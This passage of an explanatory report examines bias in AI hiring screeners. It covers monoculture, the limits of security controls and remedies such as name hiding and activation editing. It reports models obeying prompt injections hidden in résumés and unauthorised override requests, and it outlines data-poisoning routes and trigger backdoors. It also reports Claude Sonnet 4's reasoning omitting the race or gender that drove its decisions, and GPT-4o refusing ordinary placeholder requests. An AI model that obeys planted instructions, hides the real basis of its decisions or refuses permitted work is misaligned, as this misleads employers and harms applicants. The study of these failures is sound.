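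*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will remain jobless whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one firm may also get a job at another, because the strongest candidates have already taken jobs elsewhere. A shared algorithm would then change who is excluded but not how many. The objection is strong when employers rank applicants until they fill every post, and weaker when software applies a fixed cut-off and leaves posts empty. Even if the number of people excluded stays the same, one group could end up at the bottom of every employer's list. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) adds that sharing an algorithm can reduce the average quality of decisions as well as harm particular applicants.

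*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models scored how applicants played online games and were not language models. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed all ten screens. At the same average rejection rate, about 0.02% would have failed all ten if each decision had been independent, and 41.8% if the decisions had always agreed.

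The 0.02% is a rough benchmark because some positions were more selective than others. Some repeated rejection is also reasonable, since a person unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. To investigate this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how every applicant would have fared with every model, and found that each would have passed at least one. But applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications each for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

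The researchers also re-analysed the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large employers, and found that the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. This supports the view that shared algorithms contribute to repeated rejection, but it is not conclusive, because fictitious applicants probably differ less in suitability than real ones.

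Overall, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But after a correction for multiple tests, 10.6% of the individual positions examined showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so these figures may not represent all applicants.

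Employers that use the same language model may agree on applicants less often than those that used pymetrics, because their vendors write different instructions, job postings vary, and small changes to a résumé can change a model's answer. This instability is a fault in a screener, but it can give a rejected applicant another chance elsewhere. Employers that use different language models, however, may still share a bias. Wang and colleagues point out that a minority of employers account for most human hiring discrimination, whereas the patterns they found recur across developers. This concern applies most clearly to the preference for women, which every post-trained model showed, and less to disability, where the direction of the bias varied.

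### What a rejected applicant can find out

The pymetrics data cover real people who repeatedly failed automated screens, but they record recommendations rather than employers' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because positions averaged 2,404 applications each, too many for staff to review by hand. The studies of language models found worse treatment of invented applicants, or of volunteers whose interviews led to no job. The claim that disabled people or members of lower castes have missed out on real jobs because of language models is an inference from those experiments. It may well be true, but confirming it would require employers' records of what the models recommended and which groups the applicants belonged to.

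Applicants are less able than researchers to confirm that screening software is biased. Researchers can submit the same résumé under another identity and compare the results, but a rejected applicant sees only one outcome. The employer may send a standard refusal or no reply at all, leaving applicants unaware that software recommended the rejection. Even if they know about the software, they can't tell from a low score whether the cause was missing experience, a way of writing or a year of illness. Applying elsewhere may not bring a fresh assessment either. The assessment company pymetrics reused each person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could affect several applications.

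Applicants who suspect that hiring software is biased against disabled people have a reason to leave the disability question blank. Without their answers, though, the employer can't check whether its software selects disabled people less often.

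## Why standard cybersecurity controls do not address the bias

An employer's security staff will often review recruitment software before the company buys it. They may check who can log in, how the vendor encrypts résumés and whether an outsider could break in. A product can pass all these checks and still favour one group of applicants, because the checks are designed to detect unauthorised acts and a biased model may be working as its owner permits.

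Security specialists usually describe their aims as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody can change the data or software without permission, and availability means the system works when authorised users need it. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, describes a system as secure if it can maintain all three by preventing unauthorised access and use.

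The argument that security controls miss bias has four steps:

1. Security controls prevent or detect unauthorised acts.
2. A model can learn a bias from data that nobody has tampered with, and show it when answering people who are entitled to use it.
3. In that case, the controls have no unauthorised act to prevent or detect.
4. A clean security review is therefore evidence against tampering, but not evidence that the model treats groups alike.

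There is good evidence that bias can arise without an attacker. OLMo learned from ordinary web text to associate most occupations with men, and Törnberg's models marked down African American Language in response to ordinary requests. The claim that security controls deal only with unauthorised acts is easier to dispute, because some definitions of integrity are broad enough to cover skewed data.

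Security checks can miss even unequal access to a service. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage tests, Claude 3 Opus refused more requests about Black applicants than about white ones. A refusal is still a response from a working service, so an uptime monitor would normally record no fault.

### A matching checksum on a skewed file

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model on a company's file of 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women with similar qualifications. The company's recruiters interviewed 1,500 of the men (30%) and 750 of the women (15%). Before sending the file, the company calculates a checksum, a short code computed from the file's entire contents. The vendor repeats the calculation on its own copy and checks that

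*H*(file received) = *H*(file sent),

where *H* is the formula that produces the code. With a modern cryptographic formula, changing a single letter produces a different code. A match is therefore very strong evidence that the vendor has an exact copy of the file, including the recruiters' preference for men.

If an analyst corrected the skew by relabelling 750 of the rejected women as interviewed, the checksum would no longer match. A checksum shows that the data has changed, but not whether someone corrected it or sabotaged it.

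A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends that organisations sign their original data and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. In the example, the company's signature would be genuine, and the file would accurately record what its recruiters decided.

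Encryption stops outsiders from reading the file, but the training software has to decrypt it and learns from the same decisions. The guidance also recommends data masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic invented ones that keep the same distribution of values. If the vendor masked the applicants' names and addresses this way, the interview rates of 30% and 15% could stay the same.

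Some privacy controls can make bias harder to measure. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to data or results to limit what anyone can learn about one person. This noise would distort selection rates most for small groups, such as applicants with a particular disability. If it changes the number of successful applicants by three, the selection rate changes by 0.3 percentage points in a group of 1,000 but by 15 points in a group of 20. NIST also warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness.

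### Permissions in one hiring system

Access rights determine who can read data, change settings or approve exceptions. Roy and colleagues tested how well a language model follows such limits. In one experiment, a user without the necessary permission asked the model to waive a mandatory qualification for a candidate and shortlist that candidate.

When the prompt contained no rule about what users could change, the four models obeyed about 65% of the time. Forbidding all overrides, or allowing them only for certain users, reduced this to 6%. The researchers also replaced the spaces in the user's request with a symbol, which helped the models distinguish the request from the system's own instructions. With both controls, the models obeyed about 1% of the time.

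Candidates can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés. Marking the résumé as untrusted text reduced compliance with these instructions from about 96% to below 6%, but the improvement was uneven. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed hidden instructions even with both a warning and the marking in place.

These controls govern whose instructions the model follows. To learn whether models scored equally qualified candidates the same, Roy and colleagues had to run a separate test, in which they put names associated with five racial or ethnic groups on the same résumés. Nemotron-3-Ultra produced 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three models produced none. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's names.

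Two of the models without significant name differences, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were vulnerable to hidden instructions until the researchers protected them. Doing well on a test of names therefore does not mean that a model is secure. The researchers tested bias and the security controls separately, so the experiments do not show whether adding the controls changes a model's bias. An employer should check this, because marking a résumé changes its text, and Seshadri and colleagues found that even replacing line breaks with spaces could reorder a shortlist.

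Permissions also don't prevent discrimination by people who have them. In the same hiring system, three of the four models followed every request from an authorised user, including requests to reject a candidate who met all the requirements. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a system can correctly follow an administrator's instructions even when they amount to an inappropriate hiring practice.

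### Scans, penetration tests and patches

A vulnerability scanner compares a system's software and settings with a catalogue of known flaws, such as an outdated component that lets an outsider run commands. A model's tendency to mark down career gaps is not in such a catalogue. It is spread across the numbers that the model learned in training, so there is no version number or faulty line of code for the scanner to find.

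In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system or make it do something forbidden. For a language model, this can include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. Roy and colleagues note that prompt injection is prominent in the list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. One successful attack is enough to prove that the flaw exists, but bias requires different evidence because one rejected résumé proves very little and the tester has no barrier to break through.

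Security testers could look for bias if instructed to, but they would need paired applications and a statistical comparison. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, could also help find bias, but only if their rules accepted a pattern across many decisions as evidence instead of requiring one reproducible break-in.

Patching fixes known flaws. A vendor can patch the web page where applicants upload their résumés without affecting the model's bias. If an update replaces the model, the bias may shrink, grow or change direction. In the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) point out that even some security weaknesses are hard to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data.

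### Why a single log entry cannot reveal bias

Logs record events such as who opened a file and when. Security staff can often learn a lot from one entry. For example, a login from the account of an employee who left last year is suspicious by itself.

An attack on a hiring model can also leave evidence in a single record. Roy and colleagues compared the models' answers before and after attempts to change a decision. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, the justification had a new problem, such as a claim, unsupported by the résumé, that the candidate met a requirement. When the decision stayed the same, such problems appeared in eight of 2,098 cases. A reviewer who compared the log with the résumé might therefore catch many successful attacks.

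A single log entry may not reveal bias. Suppose a hospital's software recommends 50% of male applicants and 45% of equally qualified female applicants, and a log entry shows that it rejected a particular woman. The probability of that rejection is 0.55 with the bias and would be 0.50 if women had the same chance as men. The entry is only 1.1 times as likely with the bias as without it, so it provides almost no evidence of bias.

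The number of applicants needed in each group to detect the difference is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the result is about 1,560 men and 1,560 women. If the gap were 2.5 points instead of 5, the hospital would need about 6,260 of each. Its log would also have to record each applicant's sex, or link to a record that does, which a log designed for security has little reason to do.

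Anomaly detection looks for patterns across many entries, but it compares them with a baseline of normal behaviour. If the software has favoured men since the hospital installed it, that preference is part of the baseline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from data drift, in which new data gradually become different from the training data, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. A bias present from the start produces neither kind of change, although suddenly removing it could set off an alarm.

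### What a vendor's certificate covers

Employers often rely on certificates because they cannot inspect a vendor's systems. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor has found that the vendor's information security management meets an international standard. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's findings on the vendor's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

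Processing integrity is the most relevant to bias because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But software can send every résumé to the model, record each score correctly and apply the right cut-off even if the scores are biased. An employer cannot learn from either kind of document alone whether the vendor has compared results between groups.

A certificate for the training data can have the same limitation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations consider requiring providers of datasets and models to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. The company with the 10,000 past applications could honestly give this certificate, because nobody had compromised its file.

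Security controls can still support work on bias, mainly by protecting the data and preserving the records that a fairness test needs.

| Control | Possible contribution to work on bias |
|---|---|
| Access rights | Limit who can change the instructions or cut-off after a fairness test |
| Encryption | Protects the information about race, sex or disability that the employer needs to compare groups |
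| Checksums and signatures | Show that the model or dataset in use is the version that the employer tested |
| Vulnerability scans and penetration tests | Find ways for outsiders to alter scores or for applicants to manipulate them |
| Logs | Supply the scores and decisions needed to calculate selection rates |
| Anomaly detection | Can flag a sudden change in selection rates, if the employer monitors them by group |
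| Patch and update records | Show when the model or its instructions changed, so that the employer can repeat the test |
| Vendor certificates | Provide evidence that the vendor controls changes and keeps reliable records |

### How official frameworks divide the work

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "secure and resilient" and "fair – with harmful bias managed" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI and describes "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable. Its appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software concludes that earlier frameworks and guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias in AI systems.

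The same appendix identifies gaps in how earlier guidance dealt with attacks on AI, such as extracting a model or working out whose data trained it, so it is evidence that security guidance in 2023 was incomplete for AI in general, not only for bias. Newer publications have concentrated on the security gaps. Megas and colleagues apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, cover only cybersecurity, and point to the AI RMF for broader guidance on responsible use. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* also describes the draft as a complement to the AI RMF, which covers bias and fairness.

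The draft's examples of systems to secure include AI that insurers use to set premiums. An insurer could follow all of the draft's advice on protecting such a system and still charge one group more than another without justification. The insurer would be wrong to treat compliance as evidence of fair pricing, though the unfair pricing would not be a failure of the draft.

NIST's profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, also treats bias and information security as separate risks. FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1*, an online guide to the profile, lists twelve risk categories and has a section on "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the twelve risks, with separate entries for bias and information security. The bias entry includes differences in performance between groups or languages, possibly caused by unrepresentative training data,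 while the information security entry concerns hacking, malware and phishing.

The European Union's AI Act also addresses bias and cybersecurity separately for high-risk systems. Article 10 covers data quality, including possible bias, while Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

NIST could still change how it divides security and bias between its documents. It published the Cyber AI Profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and version 1.0 of the *AI Risk Management Framework* is under revision, according to the framework's web page (2026). For now, if a company gives its security department only the security documents, probably nobody will be responsible for bias unless the company has assigned it to another department.

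### When an attacker plants the bias

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour, and is the clearest case of bias as a security problem. Suppose the recruiters in the earlier example had interviewed 1,500 women instead of 750, and an attacker then changed 750 of those records to "rejected". The altered file could be identical to the one that recorded the recruiters' own preference for men. Training on either file could produce the same model and deny the same applicants interviews.

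Security controls can help only with the attacker's version of the file, because only that version was changed without authorisation. Even then, a checksum reveals the change only if the company calculated it before the attack, because one calculated afterwards would match the poisoned file.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes two ways to poison public datasets without breaking into anybody's computer. One targets datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which users download the content themselves. An attacker can buy expired addresses and replace the content. About $1,000 would buy enough control for an effective attack on many datasets, and in some cases $60 would. A checksum recorded when the curators compiled the list would reveal the replacement.

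The other method is to alter pages shortly before they are copied. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot twice a month, so an attacker can make false edits just before it, when editors have too little time to remove them. The analysis cited in the guidance estimates that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A checksum of the published snapshot would not help, because the snapshot would already contain the false edits. General web crawls, the main source of pretraining text, are even harder to protect because they have no trusted curators and no original version to compare with.

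These estimates show that poisoning is feasible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it to make hiring or lending software discriminate. Such an attack could be hard to detect with a fairness test. Kressel and colleagues warn that poisoned data can install a backdoor, which changes a model's output only when a particular trigger appears in the input. If the trigger were the name of one college, the model could treat men and women equally in a standard test and still reject that college's graduates. Restricting who can edit the training data would protect against this attack better than a fairness test would.

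Some defences against poisoning work poorly against ordinary social bias because they assume that harmful material is rare. One defence recommended in the guidance is to trust web content only if it appears on many sites, since an attacker would struggle to alter them all. But a common stereotype also appears on many sites, so it would easily pass this test. Another defence is to combine several models and use the answer they agree on, in case poisoning has affected only a few of them. This would not remove a preference that the models share, such as the preference for women that Wang and colleagues found.

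A defence against data poisoning could worsen bias. The guidance suggests using software to remove statistically unusual material before training. African American Language is rare in training text, so a carelessly designed filter could remove it as suspicious. This is an inference from how the defence works, but developers could check it by measuring how much of each group's writing their filters remove.

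### The case for treating bias as a security risk

Some security guidance covers bias, so the boundary between security and fairness is less firm than the frameworks' scope statements suggest. Kressel and colleagues, writing for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, exclude fairness from their scope because they say it does not directly concern security. Yet their table of threats includes an entry for "AI bias", which covers discriminatory treatment of individuals or demographic groups, whether the bias comes from unrepresentative data or was planted by attackers.

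The entry's controls for this threat are less convincing. It lists six from NIST's general catalogue: assessments of the controls themselves, a baseline configuration, a security and privacy plan, rules of behaviour for users, management of developers' changes, and records of where the data came from. All six could help organise work on bias, but none compares outcomes between groups. The entry also recommends close attention to the data's statistical properties and the system's performance. That is closer to a fairness test, but a company could monitor overall accuracy without separating the results by group.

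The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives more practical guidance. Under a heading on statistical bias, it recommends auditing training data regularly, using representative data, and collecting observed cases of biased output for use in further training. A security team that followed this advice could find groups missing from its data and would have examples of biased output to investigate.

However, the guidance defines a biased system as one with "systematically inaccurate behavior". The file of 10,000 applications is a complete and accurate record of the recruiters' decisions. A model that predicts those decisions correctly is accurate by that standard, even though it recommends men twice as often as women with similar qualifications. Auditors would find the problem only if they also checked whether the decisions were fair. NIST recommends involving experts from outside engineering in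 work on AI bias.

The strength of the opposing view also depends on what "integrity" means. The guidance uses a definition from the American intelligence agencies that has a narrow and a wide version. The narrow version applies to data in transit and requires that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly, a standard the skewed file meets. The wide version is how far people can trust the data based on their origin, history and conformity with "all business rules" about how they relate to other data. The skewed file could fail the wide version if the company had a rule that equally qualified men and women must have similar interview rates in any training file. Bias would then be an integrity problem, but somebody would still have to write the rule and calculate the rates.

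Bias can also create a security weakness. Kressel and colleagues include the exploitation of a model's biases in their list of attacks on AI systems. For example, if a lender's fraud software rarely flags applications written in polished English, a fraudster who discovers this can use a language model to write them. Job applicants might also gain an advantage by writing their résumés with the employer's model, given the preference that Xu and colleagues found. Security staff have good reason to know about such biases, even when they don't disadvantage a protected group.

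A company therefore has a reasonable case for recording bias in its security risk register, which lists each risk, who is responsible for it and what they will do about it. If the company has no other process for managing AI risks, an entry at least makes someone responsible for the problem and sets a date for reviewing it. The entry should also name the fairness test, the groups to compare and the result that would require action. If it lists only the six controls from *SAFE-AI*, the company could mark the risk as treated without comparing how its software scores two groups of applicants.

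## What reduces the bias and at what cost

Developers can reduce bias in the training text, in post-training or inside the finished model. A business that buys access to a model can usually change only the model's instructions, the applications the model receives and the process in which the model is used. Removing names from applications eliminates the bias that names cause, and editing a model's internal activity has worked well in one set of experiments. Instructions against bias take less work than either but are unreliable. Several remedies have side effects, such as changing how many applicants a model accepts.

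### Changing the filters

Filters remove some groups' writing more often than others'. One remedy is to loosen or replace them, but a new filter may shift the loss to another group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over Common Crawl text that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter that compared pages with a reference collection of web text removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. These figures concern text about well-known people, so they may not apply to text that ordinary people write.

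Loosening the filters doesn't necessarily make a model worse if its developer has enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on about 670 million tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered Common Crawl and on five filtered versions. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) eventually did better with the unfiltered text.

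The researchers estimate that training on 240 trillion unfiltered tokens could start to outperform training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations. Using the common approximation of six calculations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would have to go through all that text about 700 times to reach that point. Developers therefore still have a practical reason to filter.

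Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how biased they were. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues did measure bias, and found that the same quality filter raised the stereotype score for one corpus and lowered it for another. A developer that changes a filter therefore has to test the resulting model for bias.

### Adding counterparts with the group swapped

Developers can also add a copy of each sentence with the group swapped, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. For example, they would add "The engineer finished her design" to a corpus that contains "The engineer finished his design". If a corpus has 80 sentences with "he" and 20 with "she", adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each. The prediction with the lowest penalty then moves from 80% "he" to 50%.

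In the BabyLM experiment, this largely stopped the growth of gender bias during pretraining. The more targeted swaps in *Rewriting History*, limited to documents about stereotyped professions, reduced gender bias in models of two sizes. The billion-parameter model started with more bias and improved more.

Mechanical swapping also creates false or unnatural text, such as a history of the papacy with female popes. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues explain that training on such text can make a model worse at language. They had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence in a more natural context, then discarded the sentences that were most ambiguous to the model being trained. This reduced bias in five models without the usual loss of language ability, but the largest had only about a billion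 parameters.

*Dual Debiasing* (2025) describes a related risk, that a crude remedy can erase factual information about gender along with the stereotype. A model should not favour "he" over "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should still favour "he" after "The king laughed because".

Swapping words works best when a group has an obvious counterpart. Software can replace "he" with "she", but no single word turns a career interrupted by illness into an uninterrupted one. Testing changes to the training data is also expensive. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* notes that developers often choose their data with rules of thumb or small experiments because they cannot retrain a full model for every option.

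### Rebalancing post-training

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so developers can rebalance it more cheaply. For example, OLMo 3's safety examples supported equality for disabled people less often than racial or gender equality. Its developers could add examples about disability, repeat post-training, and compare the model's hiring decisions before and after.

The main risk is creating the opposite preference, because preference training can amplify a small imbalance in raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the answer that favours a woman 52% of the time, which gives odds of 0.52/0.48 ≈ 1.083. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example of preference training, the ideal solution multiplies the model's odds by 1.083¹⁰ ≈ 2.2. A previously neutral model would then favour the woman 69% of the time.

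*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) shows an overshoot from a different kind of later training, called unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has learned. Unlearning turned Mistral 7B's 29-point preference for the stereotyped answer (60.8% against 31.4%) into a 17-point preference for its opposite (53.5% against 36.6%). The same method left another model, Zephyr 7B, still favouring the stereotype by 7.5 points. The study counts Mistral's reversal as an improvement because it treats a higher rate of anti-stereotyped answers as less bias, but an employer would want the two rates to be equal.

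Rebalancing may also change a model's answers without removing what it learned in pretraining. Gadhia and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this, and the job stereotypes that remained in OLMo 3's stories are consistent with it.

### Instructions against bias

A vendor can tell the model to ignore race and sex. This costs almost nothing and requires no access to the model's internals, but the person's name stays in the prompt and can still affect the answer.

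*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction in Japanese. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 female and 12 male names. Women's scores averaged 0.162 points higher than men's without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. This reduction was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out one larger than about 0.07 points. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

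*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two changes to the prompt on seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. It used 120 real résumés and asked the models how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most recommended lower pay for women.

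One change to the prompt asked the models for a reason, and the other told them to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reliably reduced the bias, and with one of the changes Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for a reason made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. The study cannot show how much each change affected the bias, because its bias score combines p-values, which depend on the sample size as well as the size of the gap.

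Asking newer models for reasons worked no better. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for a two- or three-sentence explanation before each decision. When the models compared two résumés, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, although it narrowed in some models. The explanations were short, so this result does not contradict the evidence that longer built-in reasoning reduces bias in some models.

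### Hiding names

When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder, women's advantage in the four models they could analyse fell by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero. This was inevitable because the male and female versions of each résumé were now identical. The experiment therefore showed that the name indicated gender in these résumés, but not that hiding names is enough to remove the bias when models assess real ones.

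GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave that model out of the analysis. An employer that hides names should check for refusals before relying on the results.

Real résumés contain many proxies for ethnicity and gender besides names. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified the groups as the résumés included more of these details. The score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, and 1 is perfect.

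| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The details also affected decisions. Across the 18 models, résumés whose details were associated with Chinese and white men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian women did worst. Some activities, such as a robotics club, might be relevant to a job, but in a separate test of four models, the Chinese version won most often even when only the listed languages differed.

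Deleting the list of languages would not solve the problem. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave 620 Australian résumés the same language entry and varied only the description of community work and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but were right between 9% and 69% of the time when the clues were subtle.

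Chen and Xiao, however, found almost no effect on screening. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. The two studies used different models, résumés, details and measures. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group had the top score for a job, so a one-point difference could decide the result. A model that can infer someone's background may not use it, so an employer has to test whether the model can infer it and whether it affects the scores.

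Hiding more of the résumé also removes useful evidence. A sentence about running a mosque's food bank may reveal an applicant's religion as well as their management experience. Software can delete a name or a language field by rule, but it would have to rewrite or discard that sentence to remove the clue about religion.

### Editing the model's internal activity

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) compared anti-bias instructions with a direct change to the model. Karvonen and Marks gave models real information technology résumés with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles.

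With short prompts, the average gaps in interview rates were small. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 percentage points on average and 15 points with some individual instructions. Whenever substantial gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates.

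The gaps were hard to predict. Details about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering largely removed the gaps, but telling them to be highly selective brought the gaps back. Deleting phrases from Meta's description that might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, such as people "from all backgrounds", made little difference.

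The internal edit changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each of its layers. It has four steps:

1. The researchers run the model on invented decisions that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. They subtract one group's average from the other's, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the groups differ.
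3. They calculate how far each group's average lies along *u* and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model processes a real application, software moves every activation, *v*, to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 3. Two equally qualified applicants from different groups have activations of (7, 1) and (4.6, −2.2), which lie at 5 and 1 along *u*. The edit moves the first back by 2 and the second forward by 2, leaving everything unrelated to *u* the same. Both become (5.8, −0.6), so the model can no longer distinguish them. The researchers make this edit for race and gender at every layer.

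The table gives the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions. A positive figure means that Black candidates had the higher rate. The last column shows the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details | With details and the edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.5 points | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 points |
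| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit also reduced bias when résumés had no names but signalled race through an alumni group. Mistral had favoured résumés that mentioned a group from a historically Black college over those that mentioned one from a mostly white college by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured the mostly white college by about 1 point, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction for race.

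Karvonen and Marks report remaining gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, but these are averages over the four instructions, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. With one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, more than the 3.6 points before the edit.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Mistral's racial gap closed almost entirely because it accepted fewer Black candidates. Their acceptance rate fell from about 46% to 33%, while the rate for white candidates stayed near 33%. Employers might consider that fair, but they should know that acceptance rates can shift before they set a cut-off.

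Only someone with access to a model's internals can make this edit, which excludes most customers of closed commercial models. The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Disability bias might be harder to remove, since disabilities differ so much that one direction may not represent them all. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) adds that removing an attribute does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute can be entangled with relevant information. For example, removing gender might also weaken the model's representation of midwifery experience.

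### Changing the process

An employer can reduce some unfairness without changing the model. Models may favour the first applicant in a list, so software should at least randomise the order. This prevents any group from always coming first, but one applicant still gets an advantage by chance. Tan and colleagues instead ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. With four applicants, four rotations would put everyone in each position once, but would cost four times as much as a single run.

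The software should also allow ties between applicants. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between nearly identical résumés, one group's apparent selection rate was 0.39 times that of Anglo applicants. The difference disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

Scoring each criterion separately makes a decision easier to check but does not remove bias by itself. Hoffstedde and colleagues asked for separate scores for relevance, experience, cultural fit and overall quality. Women still scored 0.141 points higher on cultural fit, almost the same as their overall advantage. The employer can at least see which criterion produces a gap and drop that criterion if the job does not require it.

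Every remedy must be tested again when the model changes. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, point out that hand-made audits cannot keep up with how often companies retrain matching software. They propose generating the test applications with language models and measuring bias in several ways instead of with one score. They work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, which has a commercial interest in cheap audits, but the problem they describe is real.

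Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers rely on the model's recommendation, which strongly swayed people in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. The model's explanation may not help reviewers detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it listed the same military and government experience as a concern for both versions of the candidate, but accepted the Black woman, citing transferable skills, and rejected the white man.

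A reviewer who assesses a random sample of applications before seeing the model's answers would provide a more independent check. This takes more staff time, and reviewers can have biases of their own.

### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

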